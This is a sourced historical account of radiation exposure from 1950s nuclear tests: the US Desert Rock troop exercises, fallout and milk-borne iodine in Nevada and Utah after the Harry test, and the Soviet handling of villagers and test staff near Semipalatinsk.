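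The Navy's doctors were more cautious. In 1952 the Navy considered spraying radioactive material on ships to make training more realistic. Its Bureau of Medicine said it fully appreciated the need for realism, but rejected the idea because sailors might take the material into their bodies and the danger could outweigh the benefit. The Navy faced the same Soviet threat as the Army, so the threat alone did not determine how much risk a service would accept.

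The table shows how the distances and limits changed. The number of participants for 1952 is an estimate by the Defense Nuclear Agency, and the figures for 1955 and 1957 come from its histories. From 1952 on, the counts cover all Defense Department personnel in each test series, including those who worked on scientific experiments or flew aircraft.

| Year | Exercise | Participants | Nearest ordinary troops at an explosion | Dose limit for troops |
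|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Desert Rock I | 4,300 near the test, plus support troops | 7 miles | 3 roentgens |
| 1952 | Desert Rock IV | 10,600 | 4 miles | 3 roentgens in 13 weeks |
| 1953 | Desert Rock V | 20,100 | 2 miles | 6 roentgens for the series |
| 1955 | Desert Rock VI | 11,000 | – | – |
| 1957 | Desert Rock VII and VIII | 18,000 | 2.2 miles | 5 roentgens in six months |

Desert Rock II and III, later in 1951, had observers but no maneuvers. At Desert Rock II, 172 officers watched a 1.2-kiloton explosion from 5.7 miles away.

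The 1957 rules were somewhat stricter than those of 1953. A soldier could receive 5 roentgens in six months, of which no more than 2 could be prompt radiation. Test staff could receive 3 roentgens in 13 weeks and 5 in a year. The minimum distances now depended on the bomb and on the soldiers' protection. For a bomb of about 10 kilotons on a tower, troops had to be at least 4,000 yards away in the open, 2,800 in armored vehicles or 2,600 in trenches. At Smoky, a 44-kiloton tower test that later drew attention because of leukemia among its participants, the troops watched from eight miles away.

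### What went wrong in 1953

The new limits left less room for error, and several things went wrong in spring 1953. At the Nancy test on 24 March, the wind shifted and dropped fallout between the troops and their objectives. Monitors ordered one group to change course. They also measured 14 roentgens per hour, a rate at which a soldier would reach his exposure limit in 26 minutes, and the troops turned back.

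On 18 April more than 2,000 Marines took part in a test called Badger. Another wind shift blew the stem of the cloud over some of the trenches. One battalion had advanced less than 500 yards when it was ordered to halt, presumably because its dosimeter readings had passed 3 roentgens. By the time it left the trench area, some of the men had exceeded the 6-roentgen limit, and the highest badge reading was 7.1. Two helicopters flew into radiation of more than 50 roentgens per hour before they could turn away.

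A week later the AEC fired Simon, the 43-kiloton tower bomb, which was much more powerful than expected. Eight volunteer officers were in trenches 1.1 miles from ground zero. Seconds after the explosion one of them measured 100 roentgens per hour, which fell to 20 or 25 within a minute. The volunteers walked about 400 meters before trucks picked them up. Their badges recorded between 9.5 and 17.5 rem, and seven of the eight exceeded the 10-rem limit for a single test. One man, who had also volunteered at Nancy and Badger, received 26.6 rem over the three tests, slightly more than the limit for the whole exercise.

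Two Army monitors working for the test organization received more than 16 rem because they were not using their meters in an area that turned out to be contaminated. In the Encore test, the bomb missed its target by 250 meters, but the nearest soldiers were almost six miles away.

During the Nancy, Badger and Simon tests, monitors limited the harm by stopping or diverting troops who would otherwise have walked into stronger radiation. But they could only react after the bomb had exploded. Thomas Shipman, head of the health division at Los Alamos, made this point in 1956, writing that "the only good exposure is zero" and that after someone pushed the button, everyone had to live with the results.

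### One badge per platoon

Most of the men in the 1953 exercise had no radiation badge of their own. ACHRE cites 1994 Defense Department data showing that only 2,282 of the series' 17,062 participants, about 13 percent, are known to have received one. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency has since counted 20,100 participants. Because the Army surgeon general did not require units to report a one-time exposure, organizers issued one badge to each platoon of maneuver troops and one to each busload of observers. The safety organization was also short of pocket dosimeters, which soldiers could read on the spot.

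One badge can give a reasonable estimate of the radiation dose for a whole platoon if the men stay together and the radiation is fairly even. It is a poor guide to the dose of a man who crossed a patch of fallout while the wearer stood elsewhere, which matters for tests like Badger, where the fallout was patchy.

Even when the men wore badges, the badges missed part of the dose. The volunteers' badges showed an average of 14 roentgens of gamma radiation, but a later Defense Department memo put their true dose at probably 24 rem of prompt gamma and neutron radiation. Neutrons mattered mainly to people very close to the explosion. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency has since estimated that the volunteers at Simon received an average of 28 rem from neutrons. With the gamma dose, the total is about 40 rem, which would raise a man's chance of dying of cancer by about 2 percentage points on the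 standard estimate.

Badges also miss the dose from radioactive dust inside the body. Barrett finds that this dose mattered for some of the men who inspected equipment after two small explosions in November 1951, one on the ground and one under it. Some who returned to the site in January 1952 took in enough dust to give their bones up to 2.9 rem over 50 years. Internal dose was not a problem for the men who made the brief assault at Dog.

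Officials had another reason to keep records. They had foreseen claims of delayed illness several years before they gave a whole platoon one badge. After the 1946 tests at Bikini, the Veterans Administration worried that servicemen might file disability claims. In 1947 a committee advised the agency to create an Atomic Medicine Division, keep its existence confidential and publicize a radioisotope program instead. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the division never began work. In August 1952 the Army proposed to stop keeping detailed records of soldiers' exposures. According to a Defense Department letter about the proposal, the requirement was originally meant to protect the government if large numbers of veterans sued over exposure in an atomic war.

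Measurement had improved by 1957. The Defense Nuclear Agency had identified 14,880 participants in that year's series by April 1981. About 80 percent of them had worn badges, and 50 had received more than 5 rem.

### Sickness now and cancer later

ACHRE judges that the government was remarkably successful at preventing immediate radiation injury across all American atmospheric tests. More than 200,000 servicemen took part. For those who had badges, the average recorded dose was 0.6 rem, about what a person ordinarily receives in a year. ACHRE treats the men with badges as roughly representative of the rest, although gaps in the 1953 records make that hard to check.

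The number of men who received more than 5 rem, today's yearly limit for radiation workers, is less clear. ACHRE gives the Defense Nuclear Agency's estimate of about 1,200 among all test participants. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the agency's director, Major General Kenneth Hagemann, told a congressional panel in January 1994 that about 1,600 had exceeded 5 roentgens in the Desert Rock exercises alone. The two figures cannot both be right, because Desert Rock was only part of the testing program. Hagemann's number may have covered all the tests, or the agency may have revised its dose estimates between the two counts. If his number applied only to Desert Rock, nearly all 1,600 men must have taken part in 1952, 1953 or 1955, because doses in 1951 were low and only 50 men are known to have passed 5 rem in 1957. Either figure is less than 1 percent of all participants, but 1,600 would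 be about 4 percent of the 40,000 men at Desert Rock.

At a 1950 meeting of the Defense Department's Committee on Medical Sciences, a military participant said that the services were very much interested in long-term effects. But he added that getting "cancer 20 years later is just of no significance to us", because many of the men sent on nuclear missions would not come back anyway.

The remark makes some sense for combat. If a third of a unit is likely to die in an attack, adding one percentage point to the survivors' risk of cancer hardly changes the expected loss. It makes much less sense for an exercise in Nevada, where the planners expected every man to come home. The speaker was not discussing Desert Rock, which began the following year, and the December 1952 report defended the higher limits by arguing that soldiers were exposed infrequently, not that cancer was unimportant. Still,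 the military protected its men much more carefully against sickness that would appear within weeks than against cancer that would take decades. It posted monitors to stop the troops before they received a dangerous dose, but most of the men in 1953 were left with no record of their exposure.

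## How did fallout reach people in Nevada and Utah, and what were they told?

Fallout reached people in Nevada and Utah as windblown dust and, for some weeks after a test, as radioactive iodine in milk. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) watched the dust closely, posting monitors in the towns, stopping cars and sometimes telling people to stay indoors. It did much less about the milk, which probably gave young children a far larger dose than the dust did. Most of its public assurances were accurate about radiation sickness but left out delayed harm, and a few were false.

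### The morning of 19 May 1953

The Harry test took place after a three-day delay. Forecasters expected its fallout to pass over areas where earlier tests had left fallout, but the wind shifted slightly and carried it farther north. *Radiological Safety Operation* (Collison, 1953) includes the safety unit's log of that day and a memo by Frank Butrico, the monitor in St. George, Utah. Both give times in Pacific Daylight Time.

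At 5:05 a.m. the AEC exploded the 32-kiloton bomb on a 300-foot tower. The cloud rose to 44,200 feet. Aircraft crews following it sent reports that conflicted with the weather maps, so the safety staff hesitated over where to send their mobile teams. By 6:20 the radiation at Groom Mine in Nevada had reached 0.14 roentgens per hour, and the staff told people there to take cover. At 7:30 they asked residents of Mesquite and Bunkerville, two Nevada towns near the Utah border, to stay indoors. They lifted the request 45 minutes later.

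St. George, a town of about 4,500 people, had a roadblock by 7:45. Monitors there checked cars for dust and sent about one in five to a service station for washing. At 8:45 fallout began to land on the town, but Butrico noticed only that more cars needed washing and readings were rising. At about 9:10 his instruments showed 0.3 roentgens per hour inside and outside the cars. He hurried to Dixie College, where a recorder tracked background radiation, and found that fallout had been coming down for half an hour.

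Butrico telephoned the control point, which told him at 9:25 to get people under cover. The sheriff had a radio station in Cedar City broadcast the warning, and school principals got word to keep children in at recess. By 9:40, according to Butrico, most of the town was indoors. The radiation peaked soon after 10:00 at 0.32 roentgens per hour. Officials let people out again at 11:25.

Meanwhile about 200 cars had backed up at the roadblock, and the people in them waited in the fallout. Radiation there peaked at 0.18 roentgens per hour, a little over half the level in the center of town. Butrico let the drivers go sooner than he had planned because they were getting annoyed.

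Going indoors did little to reduce the gamma dose. The safety unit calculated that a person who stayed outdoors in St. George indefinitely would receive 4.12 roentgens from Harry. The town sheltered for an hour and three-quarters, which would have prevented at most 0.56 roentgens, about a seventh of the total, even if the dose rate had been at its peak throughout and the walls had blocked all the radiation. Shelter was more useful for keeping dust off people's skin and out of their lungs, but people had to be inside before the dust arrived. Officials had some reason to warn St. George early, since they had already sent two other towns indoors and set up the roadblock an hour before the fallout landed.

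The timing of the warning is disputed. *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023) discusses an allegation that the AEC falsified a report to misrepresent when its protective measures began and how well they worked. The log and Butrico's memo agree to within five minutes on when the order to take cover was given, but both come from the test organization, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the warning came later than they record, people breathed more of the dust.

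### A worker's limit for the public

In 1953 the AEC's limit for people living near the test site was 3.9 roentgens in 13 weeks. This was 13 times the accepted international level of 0.3 roentgens a week, from which it was derived. In May 1951 the AEC had gathered scientists at Los Alamos to consider a one-kiloton underground explosion that would break the surface. According to the minutes, Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Meeting of a Committee to Consider the Feasibility and Conditions* (1951), they proposed the weekly level as the limit for residents.

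Test staff had the same limit of 3.9 roentgens, but they were adults who had chosen the work and wore film badges. The public included infants and pregnant women, who had not agreed to the exposure and had no way to measure it. The limit applied to a 13-week total, so a town could receive all of it in one morning. By the standard modern estimate, 3.9 rem would cause about one extra cancer death for every 500 people exposed.

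The table gives the safety unit's estimates for seven towns, in roentgens. They assume that a person stays outdoors indefinitely.

| Town | From Harry | From all tests in spring 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, Utah | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| St. George, Utah | 4.2 | 4.75 |
| Springdale, Utah | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Rockville, Utah | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Mesquite, Nevada | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| Cedar City, Utah | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bunkerville, Nevada | 0.18 | 5.0–8.0 |

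Five of the seven towns were over 3.9 roentgens by this measure. People received less because they spent much of their time indoors. A later estimate put the total from all tests through September 1955 at 3 roentgens for St. George and 4.2 for Hurricane. Whether the AEC had exceeded its own limit therefore depended largely on how it calculated exposure.

In 1954 the AEC kept its limit of 3.9 roentgens but applied it to a whole year, which made it up to four times stricter. The commissioners approved the safety rules for the next test series in February 1955. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1060* (1955), they decided not to issue a press release but to give the rules to reporters who asked. Later the AEC's biology and medicine division proposed a further limit of 10 roentgens in ten years. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Radiological Safety Criteria for the Nevada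 Test Site*, the division described both figures as "operational guides", which officials tried to stay under but did not treat as firm ceilings, and added that somewhat larger exposures would not be hazardous.

### Dust in the air

The 3.9-roentgen limit covered only gamma radiation from outside the body. For dust that people might breathe, scientists at the 1951 meeting had proposed a separate limit of 1 microcurie per cubic meter of air, averaged over 24 hours. (A microcurie is the amount of radioactive material in which 37,000 atoms break down each second.) They were worried about lung cancer and thought particles about one micron across, a thousandth of a millimeter, were the most dangerous, because those stay in the lung, while the nose and airways catch most large ones. For particles between 0.5 and 2 microns, they proposed a lower limit of 0.01 microcuries.

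On the day of the Harry test, radioactivity in the air in St. George averaged 1.26 microcuries per cubic meter over about 26 hours. According to Collison, this was about five times the highest level that monitors had previously found in an inhabited place within 200 miles of the site. It was about a quarter above the overall limit proposed in 1951.

But that limit was no longer in force. The safety order for the 1953 tests applied the 1-microcurie limit only to particles smaller than 5 microns and allowed more radioactivity in total. Collison concluded that the air in St. George had apparently stayed within the rule because the dust was coarse. When the fallout was heaviest, half the dust by weight was in particles more than 42 microns across.

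His conclusion is reasonable under the 1953 rule, because about four-fifths of the radioactivity would have had to be on the finest dust to exceed its limit. But for particles of the size that had worried the scientists in 1951, that rule allowed up to 100 times as much radioactivity as their proposal. Under their proposal, St. George would have exceeded the fine-particle limit if even 1 percent of the radioactivity was on particles of that size.

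### From grass to a child's thyroid

Dust too coarse to breathe can still settle on pasture and put iodine-131 into milk. A cow gathers the iodine from a large area of grass, and a child's thyroid, which weighs only a few grams, concentrates it again. A gamma meter on the street measured rays from the ground around it, so it could not register any of this. A badge on the child's shirt would also have missed most of the dose, because iodine-131 damages the thyroid mainly with beta particles, which stop inside the gland.

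The AEC's own files included an estimate of children's thyroid doses. Dunning (1965), *PHS Studies in Utah*, an internal memo by an AEC safety official, came with a study proposal from scientists at the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency. The proposal cited an estimate that about 700 children under two in Washington County, which includes St. George, had received 120 to 440 rad to the thyroid from milk in 1953 alone. That is roughly 25 to 90 times the outdoor gamma dose in St. George from the whole spring series. This reconstruction depends on assumptions about how much fresh milk each child drank. Fehner and Gosling give a vaguer range, from inconsequential doses to levels that might cause thyroid abnormalities.

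A warning could have prevented most of the thyroid dose. A child who switched to canned or powdered milk on the day of Harry and stayed off fresh milk for four weeks would have avoided about 91 percent of it, leaving roughly 10 to 40 rad on the estimate above. If the family heard the warning two days late and switched back on the same date, the child would still have avoided about 75 percent. These figures assume that the iodine in local milk fell only through radioactive decay, by half every eight days. Dairies would have lost some sales, though they could have turned the milk into cheese and sold it after the iodine had decayed. In 1962 health authorities in Salt Lake City did take steps to reduce iodine-131 in the public's milk.

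There is no such warning in Collison's log for the days after Harry. Officials did suspect the milk, and on 21 May, after a conference with Dunning, they ordered samples from the St. George area and asked Los Alamos for a laboratory method of testing milk for fission products. The safety unit still had no method ready after more than two years of Nevada tests. Nobody could have told the town how much iodine its milk contained on the day a warning would have helped most, but officials could have advised parents to avoid fresh milk until they knew.

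Fear of alarming people also limited the sampling. Butrico had tried to reach the county agent and the president of the local dairymen's association, but both were out. He decided this was just as well, because "it would not take much to start wild rumors". Instead he bought a quart of milk at a store and learned from chatting with the producer that it came from the St. George herd's milking on the evening of the Harry test. He also collected milk from a farm whose goats, according to a friend of the owner, turned blue after each test, though a colleague suspected that the zinc on their fence caused the color.

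### Mapping the fallout

In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published thyroid dose estimates for every county in the mainland United States. Its scientists relied mainly on gummed film, sticky sheets that had caught falling particles at 40 to 95 stations around the country in the 1950s. They worked out how much iodine had probably landed in each county, then estimated how much reached people through pasture and milk. The average thyroid dose for Americans at the time was about 2 rad. In the worst-affected counties, including some in Idaho and Montana, the average was between 9 and 16 rad. Young children typically received several times the average for their area.

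The estimates extended the problem from a few desert towns to the whole country, because a child who drank fresh milk hundreds of miles from Nevada could have received a larger thyroid dose than an adult who lived much closer but drank none. But most counties had no monitoring station, so the scientists had to estimate fallout there from measurements taken elsewhere.

In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) simulated where wind and rain carried radioactive particles in the ten days after each of 94 tests. They took the size and height of each radioactive cloud from government records, and used reconstructed hourly weather and a grid of squares about 10 kilometers wide.

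For tests on towers, like Harry, 59 percent of their county values were within a factor of two of the Institute's, and 97 percent within a factor of ten. This strongly supports the overall amounts and the broad pattern, but a factor of ten matters a lot to someone who wants to know what landed on a particular farm. Their first results for bombs that exploded high in the air were far too low. They then adjusted the range of particle sizes until the results matched the Institute's, so the agreement for those tests does not independently confirm either map.

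Philippe and colleagues also mapped fallout from Trinity, the 1945 test in New Mexico, which the Institute's county data left out. In their simulation, the fallout reached 46 states within ten days. This fits an old discovery that X-ray film packaging made in Indiana and Iowa in 1945 was radioactive. The researchers estimated how much fallout landed on the ground but did not calculate thyroid doses. Discover's *How The Trinity Nuclear Test Spread Radioactive Fallout Across America* quotes their finding that some places outside the areas covered by the federal compensation law received more fallout than some counties inside them.

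Joseph Lyon, a University of Utah researcher, estimated that about 80 percent of Washington County's exposure came on the day of the Harry test and in the week after it (Bauman, 1990, *'Dirty Harry' Put Radiation Needle Off the Dial*).

### The sheep

On 2 June 1953 Utah officials told the AEC that several thousand ewes and newborn lambs, out of about 10,000 animals, had died that spring. The flocks had wintered north and east of the test site before returning to the Cedar City area. Local veterinarians did not recognize the symptoms. On 10 June Dunning told the commissioners that some of the surviving sheep had burns from beta radiation in their nostrils and on their backs.

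The deaths had other possible causes, since it was the driest year in two decades and the sheep were clearly underfed. On 17 June John Bugher, the head of the AEC's biology and medicine division, told the commissioners that investigators did not think radiation had caused the deaths, but that it could have contributed. Some of the AEC's consultants thought it had contributed. Robert Thompsett, a veterinarian who worked with Los Alamos, said that the AEC "has contributed to great losses".

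The AEC then ordered experiments. At Hanford, its plutonium plant in Washington State, scientists compared thyroid tissue from the Utah sheep with tissue from sheep they had deliberately exposed to radiation, and found no sign of radiation damage in the Utah sheep. Researchers at Los Alamos and the University of Tennessee irradiated the skin of healthy sheep to see whether the same sores appeared. Their early results were less clear. When the investigators met in October, some doubted that the data explained much about what had happened in Utah. At the end of the meeting, Dunning got nearly everyone to sign a statement that most of the evidence was against fallout as the cause of the sores.

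In January 1954 the AEC announced that radiation could not account for the sheep's sores or the unusual losses. The Public Health Service and the Department of Agriculture's animal bureau agreed. The State of Utah did not, and the AEC's report left out the dissenting views. The evidence gave the AEC reason to doubt that fallout was the main cause, but it was much weaker evidence that fallout had not contributed at all. Bugher had thought it possible seven months earlier that fallout had contributed. The AEC paid for 20 horses with beta burns but paid the sheep owners nothing, and the sheep owners later went to court.

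### What officials told the public

Some of the reassurance was correct. On the morning of the Harry test, several people at a uranium mine near Orderville, Utah, became ill, and the operator reported nausea, vomiting and a headache. Butrico went there the next day, took readings and estimated that the radiation had peaked at 0.04 to 0.06 roentgens per hour. He told the operator that this was too weak to cause radiation sickness. Everyone had left within an hour and a half, so they had received less than 0.1 roentgens. The dose that causes even mild symptoms is hundreds of times higher.

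The AEC also announced that none of the fallout levels in St. George or on the highway were hazardous. In the Iron County Record's *Atomic Fall Out* (1953), a Cedar City journalist pointed out that the AEC had nevertheless asked families to stay indoors, and wondered whether the radiation might "accumulate within our bodies". The announcement was accurate about radiation sickness, but it left out the possibility of cancer, which the AEC's advisers had discussed in 1951 and judged very unlikely. The AEC made the announcement before anyone had tested the milk.

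Douglas Stringfellow, the area's congressman, complained to the AEC after the Harry test. AEC officials met with him and took him to see a test. He then assured his constituents that fallout was too weak to harm their health at all. His assurance went further than the AEC's own experts had in 1950, when they expected some people to receive slightly more than a completely safe dose.

Stringfellow wrote again in October 1954, and a Utah newspaper printed the reply from Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager. In *Letter Reveals Views of Atomic Energy Commission on Nevada Tests*, Nichols (1954) wrote that "every conceivable precaution" was taken to keep the effects on or right next to the site. That was false, because in the same letter he refused an obvious precaution, holding the tests somewhere more remote, and cited "tremendous monetary savings". He also wrote that the Commission considered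 cost and convenience only once it was certain that tests would be safe. Yet in May 1953 two commissioners had remarked that luck had helped spare towns from serious fallout, and the test director had agreed.

Nichols was more careful about the sheep. He admitted that nobody knew exactly why they had died and wrote that experts had ruled out fallout. He did not mention that Utah had refused to endorse that finding, and he called the ranchers' fears groundless.

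After six years of testing, the AEC published gamma exposure figures in a booklet, including the highest for an inhabited place, a possible 7 to 8 roentgens for about 15 people at a motor court near Bunkerville. But it also claimed its measurements confirmed that fallout had "not caused illness or detectable injury to health". The measurements showed how much radiation was present, but only medical studies of the people exposed could show whether they had become ill. The word "detectable" also made the claim hard to disprove, because a few extra cancers would be difficult to distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway.

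In 1965 the Public Health Service planned such studies, including the first systematic thyroid examinations of the teenagers who had been infants in 1953. The AEC considered trying to stop the studies, but Dunning wrote that he and a colleague had decided this "might do more harm than good to the Commission". He had technical objections to the statistics and had suggested to the Service that there were better reasons than fallout for examining the children. He also hoped that putting the studies "in proper context" would avert "a potential fallout scare".

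## How did the Soviet Union treat people near Semipalatinsk and its own troops?

The Soviet Union did nothing to protect villagers from its first nuclear test, in August 1949, and people in the village of Dolon received enough radiation to make some of them sick. It evacuated more than 2,000 people before a much larger test in 1953, and in 1956 it began examining the health of people near the site. It kept the results secret from them and pressured Kazakh doctors who thought radiation was making villagers ill. It also allowed its test staff to receive much larger doses than the United States allowed its soldiers in Nevada.

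### The first test

Soviet planners wanted a large test site with almost no people or farmland, close to transport and with room for a runway. They thought it should be at least 125 miles across, according to *The Semipalatinsk Test Site* (Shkolnik, 2002), a history that draws on Soviet archives. They chose steppe about 87 miles west of the city of Semipalatinsk. Kazakh herders grazed livestock and had summer and winter camps there, and there were farming villages along the rivers. The site was also near the nuclear industry of the southern Urals, according to *The Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (Balmukhanov, 2014). Balmukhanov, who had been the chief radiologist of Kazakhstan's health ministry, first published this account in 1990.

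On 29 August 1949 the testers exploded a 22-kiloton bomb on a tower about 120 feet high. The day was rainy, with strong gusts of wind, but they had permission to ignore bad weather because the test was so important militarily and politically. They had placed 1,538 animals around the tower to study the bomb's effects, but had made no plans to protect the villagers.

Soon afterward the commander of a security battalion found the remains of a weather balloon near the edge of the test field, with melted particles stuck to it. Yuri Khariton, one of the bomb's designers, collected some of the particles in a matchbox. Others followed the trail of particles northeast in a truck with a radiation meter and found that it ran far beyond the test field.

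Shkolnik writes that this came as a complete surprise. The Soviet scientists had relied on a book by the American physicist Henry Smyth, later an AEC commissioner, that did not mention fallout downwind. Ignorance is therefore a plausible reason for the lack of precautions, but not a complete excuse. The testers had fitted two tanks with lead shielding to survey the ground near the tower, so they expected dangerous radiation there. They could have asked how far the wind might carry radioactive material.

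In early September, aircraft crossed the path of the fallout at least 15 times to map it. The area where a person outdoors could receive more than 1 roentgen was up to 190 miles long. Dolon, 73 miles from the explosion, was close to the center of the path. Shkolnik estimates that its residents received 134 to 150 rad from radiation outside the body, more than four times the 30 roentgens a year that Soviet rules then allowed for both workers and the public.

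A week after the test, surveyors measured 0.12 roentgens per hour near Dolon. By then people had already received more than 90 percent of their external dose, so evacuating the village would have done little, but a warning about milk could have done more. Shkolnik puts the thyroid dose of Dolon's children at 200 to 220 rad. About half of that dose was still avoidable if the iodine in their milk declined only through radioactive decay. According to Balmukhanov, it was a long time before the villagers learned what had happened.

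### The evacuation of 1953

Before the second test, on 24 September 1951, the testers waited for a wind that would carry the cloud over almost uninhabited land. They may have been more careful because they now knew about fallout, or because they already had a working bomb and delay mattered less. Some fallout still reached Kainar, a village 93 miles away that nobody had evacuated.

On 12 August 1953 the testers exploded the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb about 100 feet above the ground. The bomb got part of its energy from fusion and had a yield of 400 kilotons, roughly nine times that of the largest tower test in Nevada. This time they prepared for the fallout. On 31 July the regional government ordered local officials to move people out within five days, pay each evacuee 500 rubles and keep the operation secret. The official explanation was a large military exercise.

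Soldiers and officials evacuated 2,250 people from a sector reaching 75 miles from the explosion. They gathered another 12,794 in nine towns and villages, ready to leave by truck if fallout threatened them. They also moved more than 400,000 farm animals.

Accounts differ on how much radiation the planners were willing to let people receive. Shkolnik says the planners evacuated places where they expected more than 50 roentgens. Balmukhanov quotes Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's designers, as recalling that the limit was 200. Only the lower limit would have prevented radiation sickness.

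The evacuation probably saved lives. A person who stayed outdoors would have received about 1,000 rad at Taylan, 62 miles from the explosion, and 250 rad in Sarzhal, a nearby village. The dose at Taylan was far more than lethal. Sarzhal's residents came home after 16 days, when, according to Shkolnik, the radiation had returned to safe levels. Yet the same book estimates that they received 42 to 49 rad, at a time when the official limit was 15 roentgens a year (1953). They must have received nearly all of it after they returned, because they were away when the fallout landed.

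Shkolnik counts 191 people who were still in Karaul, a district center, when the cloud passed, and estimates that they received 10 to 40 rem before trucks took them away. Balmukhanov puts the number at about 60. Doctors tested their blood and measured the radioactivity on their skin, and Balmukhanov concludes that the authorities had left them there as an experiment. But elsewhere he writes that the military left people behind to look after property and livestock. The tests show that doctors took the opportunity to study these people, but they don't show that anyone had planned to expose them. He also describes evacuees slipping back to their villages at night to feed and milk their animals.

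Two years later the government responded faster when a test caused a different kind of harm. On 22 November 1955 the testers dropped a 1.6-megaton bomb, which exploded almost a mile up. They had waited for the wind to turn away from Semipalatinsk, and had ordered several railcars of window glass because they expected the blast to break windows. The blast damaged buildings in 59 towns and villages. A falling ceiling killed a three-year-old girl, and a soldier suffocated when earth buried him in a waiting area 22 miles from the explosion. The government then moved tests of its most powerful new bombs to Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic.

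### The secret clinic

On 24 August 1956 a 27-kiloton bomb exploded about 330 feet above the ground, low enough for Soviet records to class it as a ground explosion. Rain brought fallout down on parts of Ust-Kamenogorsk, a regional capital more than 200 miles away. In September the health ministry sent two teams from Moscow's Institute of Biophysics. They measured the contamination, checked whether the grain was safe to mill and examined residents. Systematic health studies near the site began with this work, seven years after the first test.

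Accounts of what the doctors found conflict. Shkolnik says that neither these teams nor later ones found any radiation sickness. Futurism's *Chernobyl's Legacy* reports that military doctors found three acute cases, and that 638 people went to the hospital with radiation poisoning after the test. The two accounts roughly agree on the radiation level in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Futurism gives 1.6 millirem per hour in mid-September, and Shkolnik gives 1.2 milliroentgens per hour about a week later. Those readings fit Shkolnik's estimate that residents received 8 to 10 rad, far below the threshold for radiation sickness. A few people might have become sick in places where rain concentrated the fallout, but hundreds of cases of radiation sickness would require much larger doses than either account gives for the city.

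In 1957 the health ministry opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk to monitor people exposed to the tests. It called the clinic Anti-Brucellosis Dispensary No. 4, after an infection that people catch from livestock. Kassenova (2009) says the military built it, and Shkolnik reports that its first staff came from the local military hospital. The clinic's work was top secret, according to *RI of Radiation Medicine and Ecology*, Semey Medical University's history of the institute that succeeded the clinic.

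The clinic enrolled about 10,000 people from three contaminated districts and a comparison group of the same size. Many people in the comparison group lived in the same villages but had moved there later. This helped doctors account for poor diet and local infections, although newcomers might have differed from long-term residents in other ways. The clinic also followed 2,000 children of exposed parents. It had a ward of 15 to 20 beds, where doctors examined villagers' blood and measured radioactivity in their urine and stool.

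Some patients' radioactivity fell to background levels after two to five days in the ward, and the doctors concluded that they had been eating contaminated local food. International Business Times' *Extent of Russian cover-up at Semipalatinsk nuclear weapon test site revealed* describes similar findings in a secret report on expeditions in 1956 and 1957, which also found contaminated soil and food across eastern Kazakhstan.

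The patients could not learn this from the clinic because secrecy rules covered contamination outside the site, residents' doses and the effects of radiation on their health. The clinic's name also hid the reason for the examinations. Its staff wrote 147 research reports, but the public could not read reports on the contamination until the early 1990s. Officials destroyed many of the clinic's records, according to Futurism, but some survived. ScienceAlert's *Russia covered up a nuclear fallout worse than Chernobyl, confidential report reveals* describes how a scientist found the secret report in the archive of the clinic's successor and passed it to a journalist.

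The clinic may have served both the villagers and the military. Its official duties included protecting the public from radiation. But Inkstick's *A Lesson in Courage From Kazakhstan* points out that data on exposed people could also help the military predict the effects of a nuclear war.

The doctors' interpretation of the data also changed. In 1990 the clinic's director reported that people exposed to up to 100 rem were as healthy as the comparison group, but the institute that succeeded the clinic later found higher death rates among exposed people, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

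### Balmukhanov's expeditions

Balmukhanov first heard about unusual illnesses in the region from a hospital doctor in the early 1950s. In 1955 he visited Dolon and Sarzhal, where he saw shepherds who had lost some of their hair and had large sores on their arms. They reminded him of descriptions of Hiroshima survivors. When his first small team reported its findings, a representative of the test site blamed vitamin deficiency, brucellosis and tuberculosis. Balmukhanov had no data on diet or disease to answer him with.

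The Kazakh Academy of Sciences then organized a larger expedition. Inkstick reports that Bahiya Atchabarov, who headed one of the academy's institutes, asked in 1957 for permission to lead it. In 1958 and 1959 the Kazakh doctors worked with specialists from the Institute of Biophysics. The teams examined more than 8,000 people, including residents of two comparison districts with similar living conditions.

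Researchers found skin changes, fragile blood vessels, low blood pressure and fatigue more often near the site. In Kainar, skin changes were 10 to 20 times as common as in a comparison village. In Dolon, permanent residents had them two to five times as often as people who arrived after 1951. The Dolon comparison is more persuasive because both groups lived in the same place and probably ate similar food.

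The Moscow specialists reasonably replied that the symptoms could have other causes. Shkolnik says that doctors found similar changes in people far from the fallout, including workers at a car repair plant in Tomsk. Bleeding gums and fragile blood vessels are also early signs of vitamin C deficiency, and the villagers had little fruit and few vegetables. Balmukhanov accepted that none of the symptoms proved radiation sickness on its own. But the specialists were not neutral either, since their institute supervised the secret clinic, and two members of the editorial board of Shkolnik's book had worked on its research.

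The argument was largely about dose. The table gives estimates of external dose in rad. The fourth column shows the estimates of Sergei Turapin, who had run the test site's section for studying contamination and revised its figures after he retired.

| Village | Year of main exposure | Institute of Biophysics, 1980 | Turapin, 1989 | Balmukhanov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolon | 1949 | 134 | 160 | More than 160 |
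| Kainar | 1951 | 7 | 41.5 | 150–200 |
| Sarzhal | 1953 | 42 | 55.7 | About 200 for people who stayed |
| Karaul | 1953 | 10 | 30.2 | More than 200 for people who stayed |

The estimates for Dolon are close, but those for Kainar differ by a factor of more than 20. Turapin told Balmukhanov that the filters used in 1951 had missed fine dust and that survey planes had flown too high. Bad filters could explain an underestimate of what people breathed, but not of the gamma rays from the ground. Shkolnik gives a reading of 0.27 roentgens per hour in Kainar ten hours after the explosion. By the usual rule for how fallout fades, that implies a total of roughly 15 roentgens outdoors. For Balmukhanov's figure to be right, the reading would have to have been about ten times as high.

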